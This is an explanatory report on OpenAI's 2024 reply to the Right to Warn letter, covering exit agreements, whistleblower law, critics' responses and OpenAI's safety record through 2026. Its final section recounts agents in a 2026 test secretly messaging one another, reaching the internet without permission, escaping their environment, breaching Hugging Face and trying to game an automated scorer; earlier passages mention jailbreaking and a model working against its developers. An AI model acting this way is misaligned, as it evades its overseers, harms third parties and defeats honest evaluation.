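# OpenAI's "proud of our track record" reply to the 2024 Right to Warn letter

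## Why AI company staff wrote the letter, and what it asked for

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to let staff speak publicly about the risks they see at work, and to promise not to punish them for it. OpenAI replied the same day that it was "proud of our track record", and pointed to an anonymous Integrity Line for employees and a new Safety and Security Committee. Over the previous three weeks, the public had learned what OpenAI asked departing employees to sign.

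### The exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff largely in equity, in the form of ownership units that vest on a schedule. Employees at technology companies generally regard vested equity as pay they have already earned. But the departure letter that OpenAI (2024) sent to people who resigned that year gave them 60 days to sign a contract called a General Release if they wanted to keep their vested units.

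In return for signing the release, leavers got only to keep the units they had already earned. Paragraph 14, a non-disparagement agreement, barred them from making "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. It had no end date and no exception for facts already public. Paragraph 10 required leavers to keep the terms of the release secret from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family. Under paragraph 11, a leaver who committed a breach was liable for damages, and OpenAI could recover the equity. Paragraph 5 allowed former staff to give information to state and federal agencies, but OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that July that the company's agreements broke federal whistleblower law.

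Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher forecasting AI progress, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. Kevin Roose's *New York Times* story on the letter, which the NZ Herald also ran, put his vested equity at roughly US$1.7 million. In a statement reprinted in *OpenAI #8*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, Kokotajlo said he and his wife had decided that his freedom to speak mattered more than the money. He confirmed the refusal on 11 May in a comment on the web forum LessWrong. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, he put the equity at about 85% of his family's net worth. He added that he was still under the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining.

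Six days later, Kelsey Piper (2024) reported for Vox, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, that OpenAI's exit agreements forbade former staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and that even admitting the agreement existed would breach it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised the next day. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it.

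Piper's second report for Vox, on 22 May, made that account harder to accept. In two cases the exit papers had expired after seven days. When one former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead told him he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales in which holders could turn their equity into cash. Altman had also signed the April 2023 incorporation documents of the company that held the equity, which gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel units or block their sale. The signatures do not prove that Altman knew about these powers, since chief executives do sign long documents without reading every clause. But the threat to equity was written company policy, and OpenAI changed it only after a journalist published the documents.

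OpenAI retreated on 23 May. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quoted the company's promise that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not a former employee had signed. OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

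For some weeks it was unclear how many people the release covered. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post that Adam Scholl co-wrote, estimated that over 500 people might have signed the agreement, and found only five who had publicly reported being free of it. The low count is weak evidence that OpenAI left people out. One former employee, Jeremy Schlatter, said he had kept quiet about his release because he was still obliged not to reveal that the agreement existed. Piper, who had stayed in touch with about half a dozen former employees, was confident that OpenAI had withdrawn the contract widely.

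Confidentiality agreements remained in force after all this. They bar people from revealing a company's private information, which OpenAI defined to include strategies, policies, operational procedures and staffing. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who went on to lead research at the AI evaluation group METR, had signed the release and wrote under Scholl's post that these agreements held back more safety criticism than the non-disparagement clause did. The clause mattered only for criticism based on public facts, because the confidentiality agreements already barred researchers from disclosing anything they had seen inside the company.

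### What whistleblower law covered in 2024

Whistleblower laws forbid retaliation, such as dismissal or a lawsuit, against someone who makes a protected disclosure, usually a report of suspected lawbreaking to an authority. The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private companies. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a patchwork of federal statutes for particular industries, such as railways and food, along with state laws and judge-made doctrines. Most leading AI developers are headquartered in California, so that state's statute matters most.

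California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024) protects employees who disclose information that they have reasonable cause to believe shows a breach of a statute, rule or regulation, if they disclose it to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. An engineer who told a newspaper about a dangerous but lawful product would therefore meet neither condition. The section also does not stop employers from acting against staff who violate trade secret confidentiality.

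In LawAI's example of the gap, a company's internal tests show that its model, with a little "jailbreaking" (prompting that gets round its safeguards), can give a bad actor very effective help in making a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and a safety tester reports the danger to the government. The California statute does not protect the tester unless the release broke some law. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, point out that a prosecutor might find a broad criminal law to fit such a case after a disaster. That possibility is of little help to an employee who has to decide whether to report the danger before any disaster happens.

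Some states protect more kinds of reports. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* cites New York, where the law also covers reports of serious and specific risks to public health or safety. Even a strong statute may not help someone who has signed a broad confidentiality agreement, because, as LawAI notes, the prospect of being sued can deter people from reporting even if a court would eventually have protected them.

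### The four principles

The signatories believed that AI could bring great benefits but also serious harms, from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over AI systems that could end in human extinction. They argued that AI companies know a great deal that outsiders do not about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and only weak duties to share that knowledge with governments. The signatories did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would fix this. The phrase fits OpenAI, where a nonprofit controlled a profit-seeking company. They concluded that until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public".

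Jacob Hilton, a signatory who had worked at OpenAI, made the argument more concrete in a post that Mowshowitz reprinted. He argued that companies reassure the public mainly through voluntary commitments, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published plan for handling severe risks from its models. Outsiders have no good way to check whether a company keeps these commitments, and an employee who sees it break one can complain only to the company itself.

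The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and will not retaliate for such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. The company will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise risk concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
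3. The company will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with those same bodies and with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. The company will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Under the fourth principle, staff should remain free to take their concerns to the public until there is an adequate anonymous process for raising them with all three recipients named in the second principle. Once that process exists, they should use it first. The signatories also accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily.

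By 4 June OpenAI had conceded much of the first principle, but the second and fourth went well beyond anything it had offered in May.

### Who signed

Eleven of the thirteen signatories came from OpenAI. Four still worked there and signed anonymously. The other seven had left: Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright, Daniel Ziegler and two more who withheld their names. The remaining two signatories were Neel Nanda, a current Google DeepMind employee who had previously worked at the AI company Anthropic, and Ramana Kumar, a former Google DeepMind employee. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

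Only seven of the thirteen signatories were former OpenAI employees, though reports often describe all of them that way. The headline of DailyAI's *Former OpenAI employees publish 'Right to Warn' open letter* (2024) gives that impression, although the article correctly mentions current staff and Google. The *New York Times* story counted nine OpenAI people in the group, but the published list has eleven. Describing everyone as former staff obscures the fact that some signatories still had jobs to lose. Kokotajlo told Roose that the current employees had stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation.

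Nanda signed for different reasons. He wrote that he had nothing he wanted to warn about at his current or former employer, and that he signed partly to show that the demands applied to every leading AI company. His signature is evidence of his support for the principles, not of a hidden danger at DeepMind.

### Did the fourth principle ask too much?

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, thought the letter was a serious error. In posts that Mowshowitz quoted at length, Achiam agreed that whistleblower protections have to exist and that public discussion of AI risk is vital. But he considered it dangerous to disclose confidential information, even with good intentions. He wrote that the policy the letter asked for amounted to "carte blanche" for safety staff to disclose whatever they saw fit.

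Achiam also feared for trust inside the companies. He argued that staff had long been free to talk publicly about AI catastrophe as long as they kept confidences, and that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if the researchers reserved a right to break those confidences.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed, citing her own experience. Colleagues there asked for her ethical concerns about product launches, even though they knew she might delay or stop one, because they trusted her to be reasonable. This is a good answer to the fear that objectors will be shut out. It is a weaker answer to the worry about leaks, since an objection raised in a meeting stays inside the company.

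As worded, the fourth principle gives staff only limited freedom to disclose. It covers only risk-related information, and under it staff should release no more than necessary and go public only after other processes have failed. A company could also limit its exposure by building the channel described in the second principle. Mowshowitz writes that Saunders and Ziegler both said the purpose was to get companies to create such a channel and make it work.

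Achiam's objection about judgement was stronger. The principle does not specify who decides whether a process is "adequate", whether it has "failed" or whether a disclosure was necessary, so in practice the employee would decide. It also does not repeat the third principle's protection for trade secrets. Employees would have to hold back from going public only if the company had a channel that reached regulators and an independent body as well as the board. A company without one would have had to tolerate public warnings as soon as it accepted the principle, although it is unclear whether the freedom to report "concerns" in the meantime covers confidential details.

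Achiam preferred a narrow protection for discussing risk without confidential material. This would have protected secrets, but it would also have excluded the inside knowledge that made employees worth hearing. He also described staff as having long been free to speak, which is hard to reconcile with the exit agreements that restricted former staff even when they relied on public facts.

Mowshowitz took a position between the two. He rejected "carte blanche" but thought the fourth principle went too far as written, because companies could not credibly promise not to retaliate and the threat of leaks would do real damage. He wanted companies to adopt the first three principles in earnest. He thought that in an extreme case an employee should break confidentiality anyway and accept the consequences. But he considered it reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist whistleblowers, a more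 modest request than protecting their jobs.

### The shortage of concrete allegations

Other critics complained that the signatories had revealed too little. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, found only one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage. Kokotajlo had said that Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India in 2022 without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Some OpenAI staff believed this version contained the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft denied that the tests used any OpenAI model. Newton also thought that such open letters contained surprisingly little about what safe development would look like in practice.

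Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, wrote more bluntly in *The Open Letter* that he had expected warnings about bias, misinformation and loss of control but found a text about contracts. He urged the signatories to speak out and take the consequences, saying they "can write books."

The signatories wrote in the letter that confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies. Newton acknowledged that this might be why the charges felt thin. Hammond's advice doesn't account for the legal and financial risks of writing a book. LawAI notes that people who wrongfully disclose trade secrets face lawsuits and criminal charges. Hilton wrote that, until shortly before the letter, staff risked losing vested equity under OpenAI's sign-on agreements if the company dismissed them for breaching confidentiality. Kokotajlo had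 already risked most of his family's wealth to keep the right to criticise the company.

The contracts explain why the signatories offered so few details, and they are good evidence that OpenAI had discouraged criticism. But they cannot show that its systems were unsafe, because outsiders can't tell whether a duty of silence hides a grave danger or nothing much.

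## What OpenAI said on 4 June 2024, and how the signatories answered

OpenAI answered the letter within hours, in a three-sentence statement. The fullest version is in Android Authority's *AI insiders call for industry safety and whistleblower protection* (2024), which the technology site updated with the response at 5:29 pm Eastern time. OpenAI said it was "proud of our track record" of building "the most capable and safest" AI systems, and that it believed in its scientific approach to risk. It agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and promised to keep engaging with governments, civil society and other communities. It said this was why employees had "avenues" for expressing concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and the company's safety leaders.

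OpenAI's "proud of our track record" reply came from a spokesperson, not from Altman. Android Authority did not name the spokesperson, but the *New York Times*, in a story the NZ Herald also ran, attributed the words to Lindsey Held.

Other outlets cut the statement in different places. Newsday ran the Associated Press story, and The Financial Gazette in Zimbabwe ran Bloomberg's text as *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Samantha Murphy Kelly wrote CNN's report, *OpenAI insiders’ open letter warns of ‘serious risks’*, and the news site Axios covered the exchange in *OpenAI insiders' call*.

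| Version | Track record | Rigorous debate | Engaging with governments | Hotline | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android Authority | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| *New York Times*, via NZ Herald | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Associated Press, via Newsday | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Bloomberg, via The Financial Gazette | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CNN, by Kelly | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
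| Axios | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

The *Times* and the Associated Press mentioned the new committee, but as background and not as part of OpenAI's answer. Bloomberg instead reported other channels: regular question-and-answer sessions with the board, and office hours with the company's leaders. It added that the hotline was open to contractors as well as employees.

Outside the quoted statement, OpenAI also told Android Authority that it had a history of holding technology back until the necessary safeguards were in place. It said it supported government regulation and took part in voluntary safety commitments. It also said it had released all former employees from non-disparagement agreements and removed the clause from its standard departure papers. It warned that open discussion must not endanger the security of its technology, because disclosures could reach "bad actors" who might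 misuse the technology and damage the United States' lead in AI.

### "The most capable and safest"

OpenAI had said nearly the same thing twice in the previous two weeks. In a safety update for an international AI summit in Seoul on 21 May, OpenAI (2024) said it was proud of models that were "industry-leading on both capabilities and safety". It used those words again on 28 May when it announced the committee, and added that it welcomed "a robust debate". Much of the 4 June statement was therefore stock language, and its first two sentences could have answered almost any criticism of the company's safety work.

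"Most capable and safest" is a stronger claim than "industry-leading", but OpenAI named no rival, benchmark or period that would let readers test it. "Safest" might mean that a model gives the fewest harmful answers, best resists jailbreaks, or is least useful to someone building a weapon, and a company could lead on one of these and trail on another. A more capable model can also do more damage when its safeguards fail, so capability and safety do not automatically go together.

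The update of 21 May came closer to offering evidence. OpenAI listed ten practices, including having more than 70 outside experts assess the risks of GPT-4o. It wrote that its models had become significantly safer, with fewer factual errors and less harmful output even under attack. But it gave no figures and compared its models only with its own earlier ones. It also acknowledged that it would need to add time for safety testing before major launches.

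The claim about holding back releases is easier to check, because the update contains a rule. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would not release a model that scored above "Medium" risk until safety measures had lowered the score to that level. An internal advisory group reviewed the reports on each model, and the company's leaders made the final decision under the board's oversight. Outsiders could read the rule but had to take OpenAI's word that the company was following it. Hilton had made the same complaint about voluntary commitments in general.

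Altman had also described OpenAI's approach rather differently. Axios noted that he had long argued that the best way to develop AI safely was to put it in the public's hands, to find and correct its flaws early. Saunders objected to this attitude in the *Times* story, saying he had not joined OpenAI to "put things out into the world and see what happens". Altman's argument is compatible with OpenAI's claim about "necessary" safeguards if those are only the ones that make a release tolerable while the company learns from it. But in that case OpenAI was claiming less than it seemed to, and much depended on who decided which safeguards were necessary.

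### The hotline and the committee

After the statement, Newton's column in Platformer added that OpenAI had "also created a whistleblower hotline", which a reader could take to mean that the company set it up in response to the letter. In a later account of its Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI (2026) dated the hotline, its 24-hour Integrity Line, to April 2024, before both the letter and Vox's reports on the exit agreements. The date comes from OpenAI itself, but it is consistent with the Associated Press's 4 June report that the company already had such measures.

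According to the same account, employees can use the line if they would rather not go to a manager, human resources, compliance or legal. The company's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible legal or policy violations, and some issues may reach the board's audit committee. OpenAI wrote this in January 2026 and may have run the line differently in June 2024. If the arrangement was the same then, an employee worried about a decision by senior management could have reported it anonymously, but the people handling the report would normally have worked for that management.

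The Safety and Security Committee was one week old. OpenAI (2024) had announced on 28 May that four directors would lead it: Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Bret Taylor, the board's chair. The other five members were senior staff: chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the heads of security (Matt Knight), safety systems (Lilian Weng), alignment research (John Schulman) and preparedness (Aleksander Madry).

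Six of the nine members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, including Altman, worked for the company. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the committee later in June, when he became an OpenAI director. OpenAI also planned to consult outside experts, including the former officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin.

Fortune (2024) said at the time that Altman's role on the committee could attract scrutiny. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very powerful AI, had resigned that month and accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". If an employee had taken the same complaint to the committee, Altman, the chief executive, would have helped judge it.

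A more basic problem with calling the committee an avenue for employees is that OpenAI's announcement did not mention hearing concerns from staff. OpenAI gave the committee the job of making recommendations to the full board on safety and security decisions, starting with a 90-day review of the company's processes. Employees could presumably have approached a member, as they could any director or executive, but that hardly required a new committee. The committee's first recommendations were not due until late August, so it could not yet support the claim of a good track record either.

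### The reply against the four principles

By then OpenAI had met most of the first principle, on criticism and vested equity. Its claim to have released "all" former employees was slightly overstated, because mutual agreements stayed in force. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever had such an agreement, according to a comment by Piper that Mowshowitz reprinted. Saunders reported that some release emails promised only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Barnes had received a similar assurance by email about some of her documents. She thought its legal status was unclear, because the original contract allowed changes only in writing signed by both parties.

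Equity remained a worry too. Later in June, CNBC reported that in at least two tender offers OpenAI had let current employees sell up to $10 million of their holdings but capped former employees at $2 million. The company's documents also allowed it to buy out a former employee at fair market value whenever it chose. OpenAI said it did not expect to change its policy of making everyone the same offers at the same price. Mowshowitz called this "not exactly a promise". The signatories had asked companies not to hinder "any vested economic benefit", a request that would cover a limit on selling if OpenAI used it to punish a critic.

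On the second principle, OpenAI offered only an internal channel, while the signatories wanted one that was also open to former staff and reached outside the company. OpenAI called its hotline anonymous but did not explain how callers could verify this. It mentioned employees and contractors but not former staff, and gave no route from the hotline to a regulator or an independent body. Still, the hotline partly answered Hilton's complaint that there "may be no anonymous reporting mechanisms" for non-criminal conduct, since, as described in 2026, it also took reports of breaches of company policy. OpenAI was not unusual in keeping its channel internal. Askell mentioned that Anthropic had an anonymous hotline for employees to report breaches of its safety policy.

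OpenAI answered the third principle, on a culture of open criticism, in general terms. It endorsed debate and promised that the company itself would engage with governments and civil society, but it did not commit to letting employees take risk concerns to the public. Its warning about security does not explain the omission, because the signatories had already written protection for trade secrets into this principle, and OpenAI could have accepted it without revealing any.

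One former employee said OpenAI had reacted badly to criticism even when it was made privately. Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on Leike's team until the company fired him, reportedly in April 2024. In a podcast interview that Mowshowitz summarised, he said that he had shared a memo about weak security with the board after a serious incident, and that human resources had formally warned him for doing so. He said OpenAI later told him the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again. OpenAI's main official reason was that he had leaked information. Mowshowitz stressed that this was only Aschenbrenner's side of the story, though he had seen no denial from the company.

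OpenAI did not accept the fourth principle, which would have protected staff who published confidential information as a last resort. The closest it came to giving a reason was its remark about "bad actors", which resembles Achiam's objection that such disclosures can be dangerous. The argument is strong for model weights or technical methods, which a rival or a criminal could use directly, but much weaker for a disclosure that a company skipped a safety review or cut short a test. OpenAI did not distinguish between these kinds of information, and its confidentiality agreements covered both.

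### What the signatories said

Ziegler, an early machine-learning engineer at OpenAI who worked there from 2018 to 2021 and helped organise the letter, gave the most direct answer to the statement. He told CNN's Kelly that it was "really hard to tell from the outside" how seriously the company took its safety commitments, especially under strong commercial pressure to move quickly. He wanted a culture and processes that let employees speak out "in targeted ways". He was saying that the public had no good way to judge whether OpenAI's systems were safe, not that they were unsafe. This was a fair reply, because the company had just called its systems the safest without naming a measure.

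In the Associated Press story that Newsday carried, Ziegler said he had not feared speaking up internally while he worked at OpenAI. But he worried that the race to commercialise AI had since put pressure on OpenAI and its competitors to disregard the risks. He said he was "less interested in scolding OpenAI" than in getting all the leading companies to accept more oversight. His experience at the company predates ChatGPT, so it cannot settle what employees faced in 2024.

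The other signatories' remarks appeared alongside the statement and did not respond to it. The Financial Gazette, carrying Bloomberg's text, reported that Hilton praised OpenAI for changing its non-disparagement policy. In his full post, he praised a slightly different change, the removal of the sign-on clause that had put the vested equity of dismissed staff at risk. He added that employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", and nothing in OpenAI's statement removed that fear.

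Kokotajlo was harsher, telling the *Times* that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do anything a human can. He said he had urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety" and spend more on guarding against the risks, and that Altman had seemed to agree but little changed. Kokotajlo also welcomed OpenAI's promise to change its exit policies, but found it worrying that the company had acted only under public pressure.

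His forecasts help explain his severe judgement. He saw a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, and a 50% chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2027. Ordinary commercial haste will seem reckless to anyone who accepts those estimates. Readers who don't have less reason to accept his overall verdict, but they can still check his claims about particular events.

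Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who represented the group without charge, argued that employees were an important line of defence for safety, and that this safeguard would be lost if they could not speak without retribution. About a week after the letter, he told Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news site, that he now represented 15 former OpenAI employees and was examining "every legal option", including a lawsuit. In his view, California law treated vested options as wages, so OpenAI could not withhold them to get people to sign a non-disparagement agreement. His clients still worried about liability if they spoke. The Associated Press noted that Stuart Russell had endorsed the letter, but quoted no response from him to OpenAI.

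### The Bing test in India

The signatories set only one specific incident against OpenAI's record, Kokotajlo's account of Microsoft's 2022 Bing test in India. Some OpenAI employees believed the test had used GPT-4. Kokotajlo had heard that the two companies' joint safety board, which was supposed to review new models for major risks before the public could use them, had not approved it. He told the *Times* that the board rarely seemed to slow anything down. He said it learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

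Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it.

Microsoft's earlier statements were consistent with either account. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That fits Shaw's denial but doesn't show which model Microsoft was using there two years later. In a 2023 document on its safety policies, Microsoft also wrote that the two companies had established the joint board's processes in 2021 and applied them to GPT-4. A review procedure therefore existed by the time of the disputed tests, whatever the companies called the body that ran it.

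Microsoft changed its account in April 2026, confirming that it had tested GPT-4 in India after a *New Yorker* investigation reported the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The Indian news outlet was summarising the investigation, for which Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. They reported that Microsoft ran the test through Bing in 2022 without clearance from the joint board and against OpenAI's advice.

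This is a second-hand report, and it is not entirely clear about who knew of the test. Madhyamam writes that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about it at the time, but also that OpenAI had advised against it. It also says that Altman did not mention the test at a board meeting and that a director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally afterwards. But the report supports Kokotajlo on the main factual dispute, indicating that the model was GPT-4 and that Shaw's denial was wrong.

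If OpenAI did advise against the test, the episode reflects worse on Microsoft than on OpenAI. But it also weakens OpenAI's claim that it held technology back until safeguards were in place, because its closest partner tested an unreleased OpenAI model on the public without the review the two companies had agreed on. If Kokotajlo was also right about what followed, the joint board then let the wider launch go ahead. Hilton told the *New Yorker* that the incident had been "kind of completely ignored". In June 2024 the public had only Kokotajlo's word against Microsoft's, and Microsoft didn't confirm which model it had used until nearly two years later.

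## OpenAI's safety record after the reply, July 2024 to December 2026

### A stock answer

OpenAI used its sentence about the track record again in July 2024, after a newspaper reported that the company had rushed the safety tests of a new model. The Verge's *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns* carried a statement from another spokesperson, Taya Christianson, who repeated the first two sentences of the June reply almost word for word but called debate "critical" instead of "crucial".

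In August 2024, OpenAI gave Fortune the same reply to a different complaint, that its safety researchers were leaving. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that about 30 people at the company had once worked on the safety of future, more powerful AI, and that only about 16 remained. He thought those leaving were "sort of individually giving up". They included John Schulman, whom OpenAI had named to its Safety and Security Committee in May.

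Kokotajlo had left in April, so his estimate was an outsider's, though OpenAI did not dispute it in the statement that Goldman printed. Headcount is also an indirect measure of safety. Some of the researchers who stayed had moved to other teams and continued similar work, and other staff worked on the safety of current models. Still, OpenAI had now replied to complaints about contracts, test schedules and resignations with one sentence that gave no facts about any of them.

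### One week to test GPT-4o

The newspaper report, from the Washington Post, concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, three weeks before the reply. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry the tests for catastrophic risks because OpenAI's leaders had already set the launch date. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

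Lindsey Held, the spokesperson who had also given the June reply, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously, confirmed that the evaluations took a single week and said this was enough time to complete them. His team had held dry runs beforehand and arranged for human evaluators in several cities. In April he had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

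The two sides agreed on the main fact but disagreed about whether a week was enough. The episode shows that OpenAI fixed the date first and fitted the tests around it. It is not evidence that GPT-4o was dangerous, since even the unhappy employees had expected it to pass. The team had to warn the internal advisory group that it would have little time to analyse the results. That weakens the fallback plan, because somebody had to read the results before deciding to use it. The team member who defended the tests also said that afterwards, "we said, 'Let's not do it again.'"

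### What former staff told lawmakers

In August 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Altman about what they called a "discrepancy" between OpenAI's statements and its conduct (The Verge, *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record*, 2024). Two weeks later, two signatories of the Right to Warn letter argued the point at greater length to California's governor and legislative leaders. *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024) supported SB 1047, a state bill that OpenAI was lobbying against. The bill would have required AI developers to publish their safety protocols and protected staff who reported serious dangers to the attorney general.

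Much of Saunders and Kokotajlo's evidence was already public: the exit agreements, the Bing test in India and the firing of Aschenbrenner. They added that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI technology, had threatened users, and that OpenAI had suffered a major security breach while claiming "strict internal security controls". Most of this concerned secrecy and broken procedures, and the chatbot was Microsoft's product. They conceded that none of it had caused a catastrophe, but said this was because "truly dangerous systems have not yet been built". Their argument was therefore largely a prediction that OpenAI's processes would fail once its models became more powerful.

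They argued that SB 1047 mostly required things OpenAI had already promised voluntarily, and that its main change was to make companies show the public they were keeping those promises. OpenAI was asking people to trust its record while opposing a way to check it, though a company can keep a commitment and still object to legal liability for it, or prefer one federal law to a set of state laws. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

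Saunders gave more first-hand evidence to a US Senate subcommittee on 17 September. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024), he said there were long periods when he or hundreds of other engineers at OpenAI could have bypassed access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He credited the company with pioneering some of the tests for dangerous capabilities, but said it had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He expected OpenAI to answer that it was improving, but doubted it would be ready in time. He had resigned in February 2024, so he had no first-hand knowledge of anything the company had fixed since.

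### Early examples of holding back

OpenAI's claim to have held technology back had some support. In 2019 it initially withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse, although Fortune (2025) recalled that some critics had suspected a publicity stunt. In February 2025 OpenAI (2025) reported that the Safety and Security Committee could delay a major release until the company had resolved any safety concerns. This was an improvement on May 2024, when the committee's job was to make recommendations.

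That summer Altman twice postponed an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. The second delay was indefinite, and The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* quoted him as wanting time for "additional safety tests". Extra caution made sense because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. OpenAI released the model in August 2025.

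OpenAI kept breaking up its specialist safety groups. Fortune (2024) reported in October that the company was disbanding its AGI Readiness team and moving its staff to other teams. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving. In March 2025 he publicly accused OpenAI of rewriting the history of its approach to safety.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

By 2026 the Preparedness Framework had two risk levels, High and Critical, each with required safeguards. That February, GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes software, became the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. Safety experts objected that the company had skipped one of the safeguards for that level. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, described this safeguard as protection against a model that deceives or otherwise works against its developers when they use it heavily inside the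 company.

OpenAI replied that the framework required this protection only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. The disagreement was over how to read a rule that OpenAI had written itself, and OpenAI had also tested the model and decided what the rule meant. Hilton had pointed out this weakness of voluntary commitments in 2024. Five months after OpenAI's reply, other OpenAI models worked on their own for days, and the company could no longer rely on the argument about autonomy.

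### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, could find and exploit security flaws. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except the date of the June alert, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

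| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a first note for other agents on an internal OpenAI system |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide the evaluation need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload an internal service; security staff respond, and testing later resumes |
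| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its own agents to the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI asked two AI research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and that 700 of those agents joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI had said in July that the agents were trying to get the test answers. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers by cheating, and wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked so that those answers would pass. The effort was useless because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to pass.

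Read narrowly, the company's 2024 claim is consistent with the breach. OpenAI had said that it held technology back from *release* until the necessary safeguards were in place, and the breach happened in internal testing. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and OpenAI (2026) said that it had never intended to release it. OpenAI also found in a later test that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by more than a hundredfold, which suggests that customers were using a much better protected system.

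But release proved to be the wrong cutoff, since an unreleased model had harmed another company. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, also took part. Its agents ran in the tests with weaker safeguards than customers' versions had, and they copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

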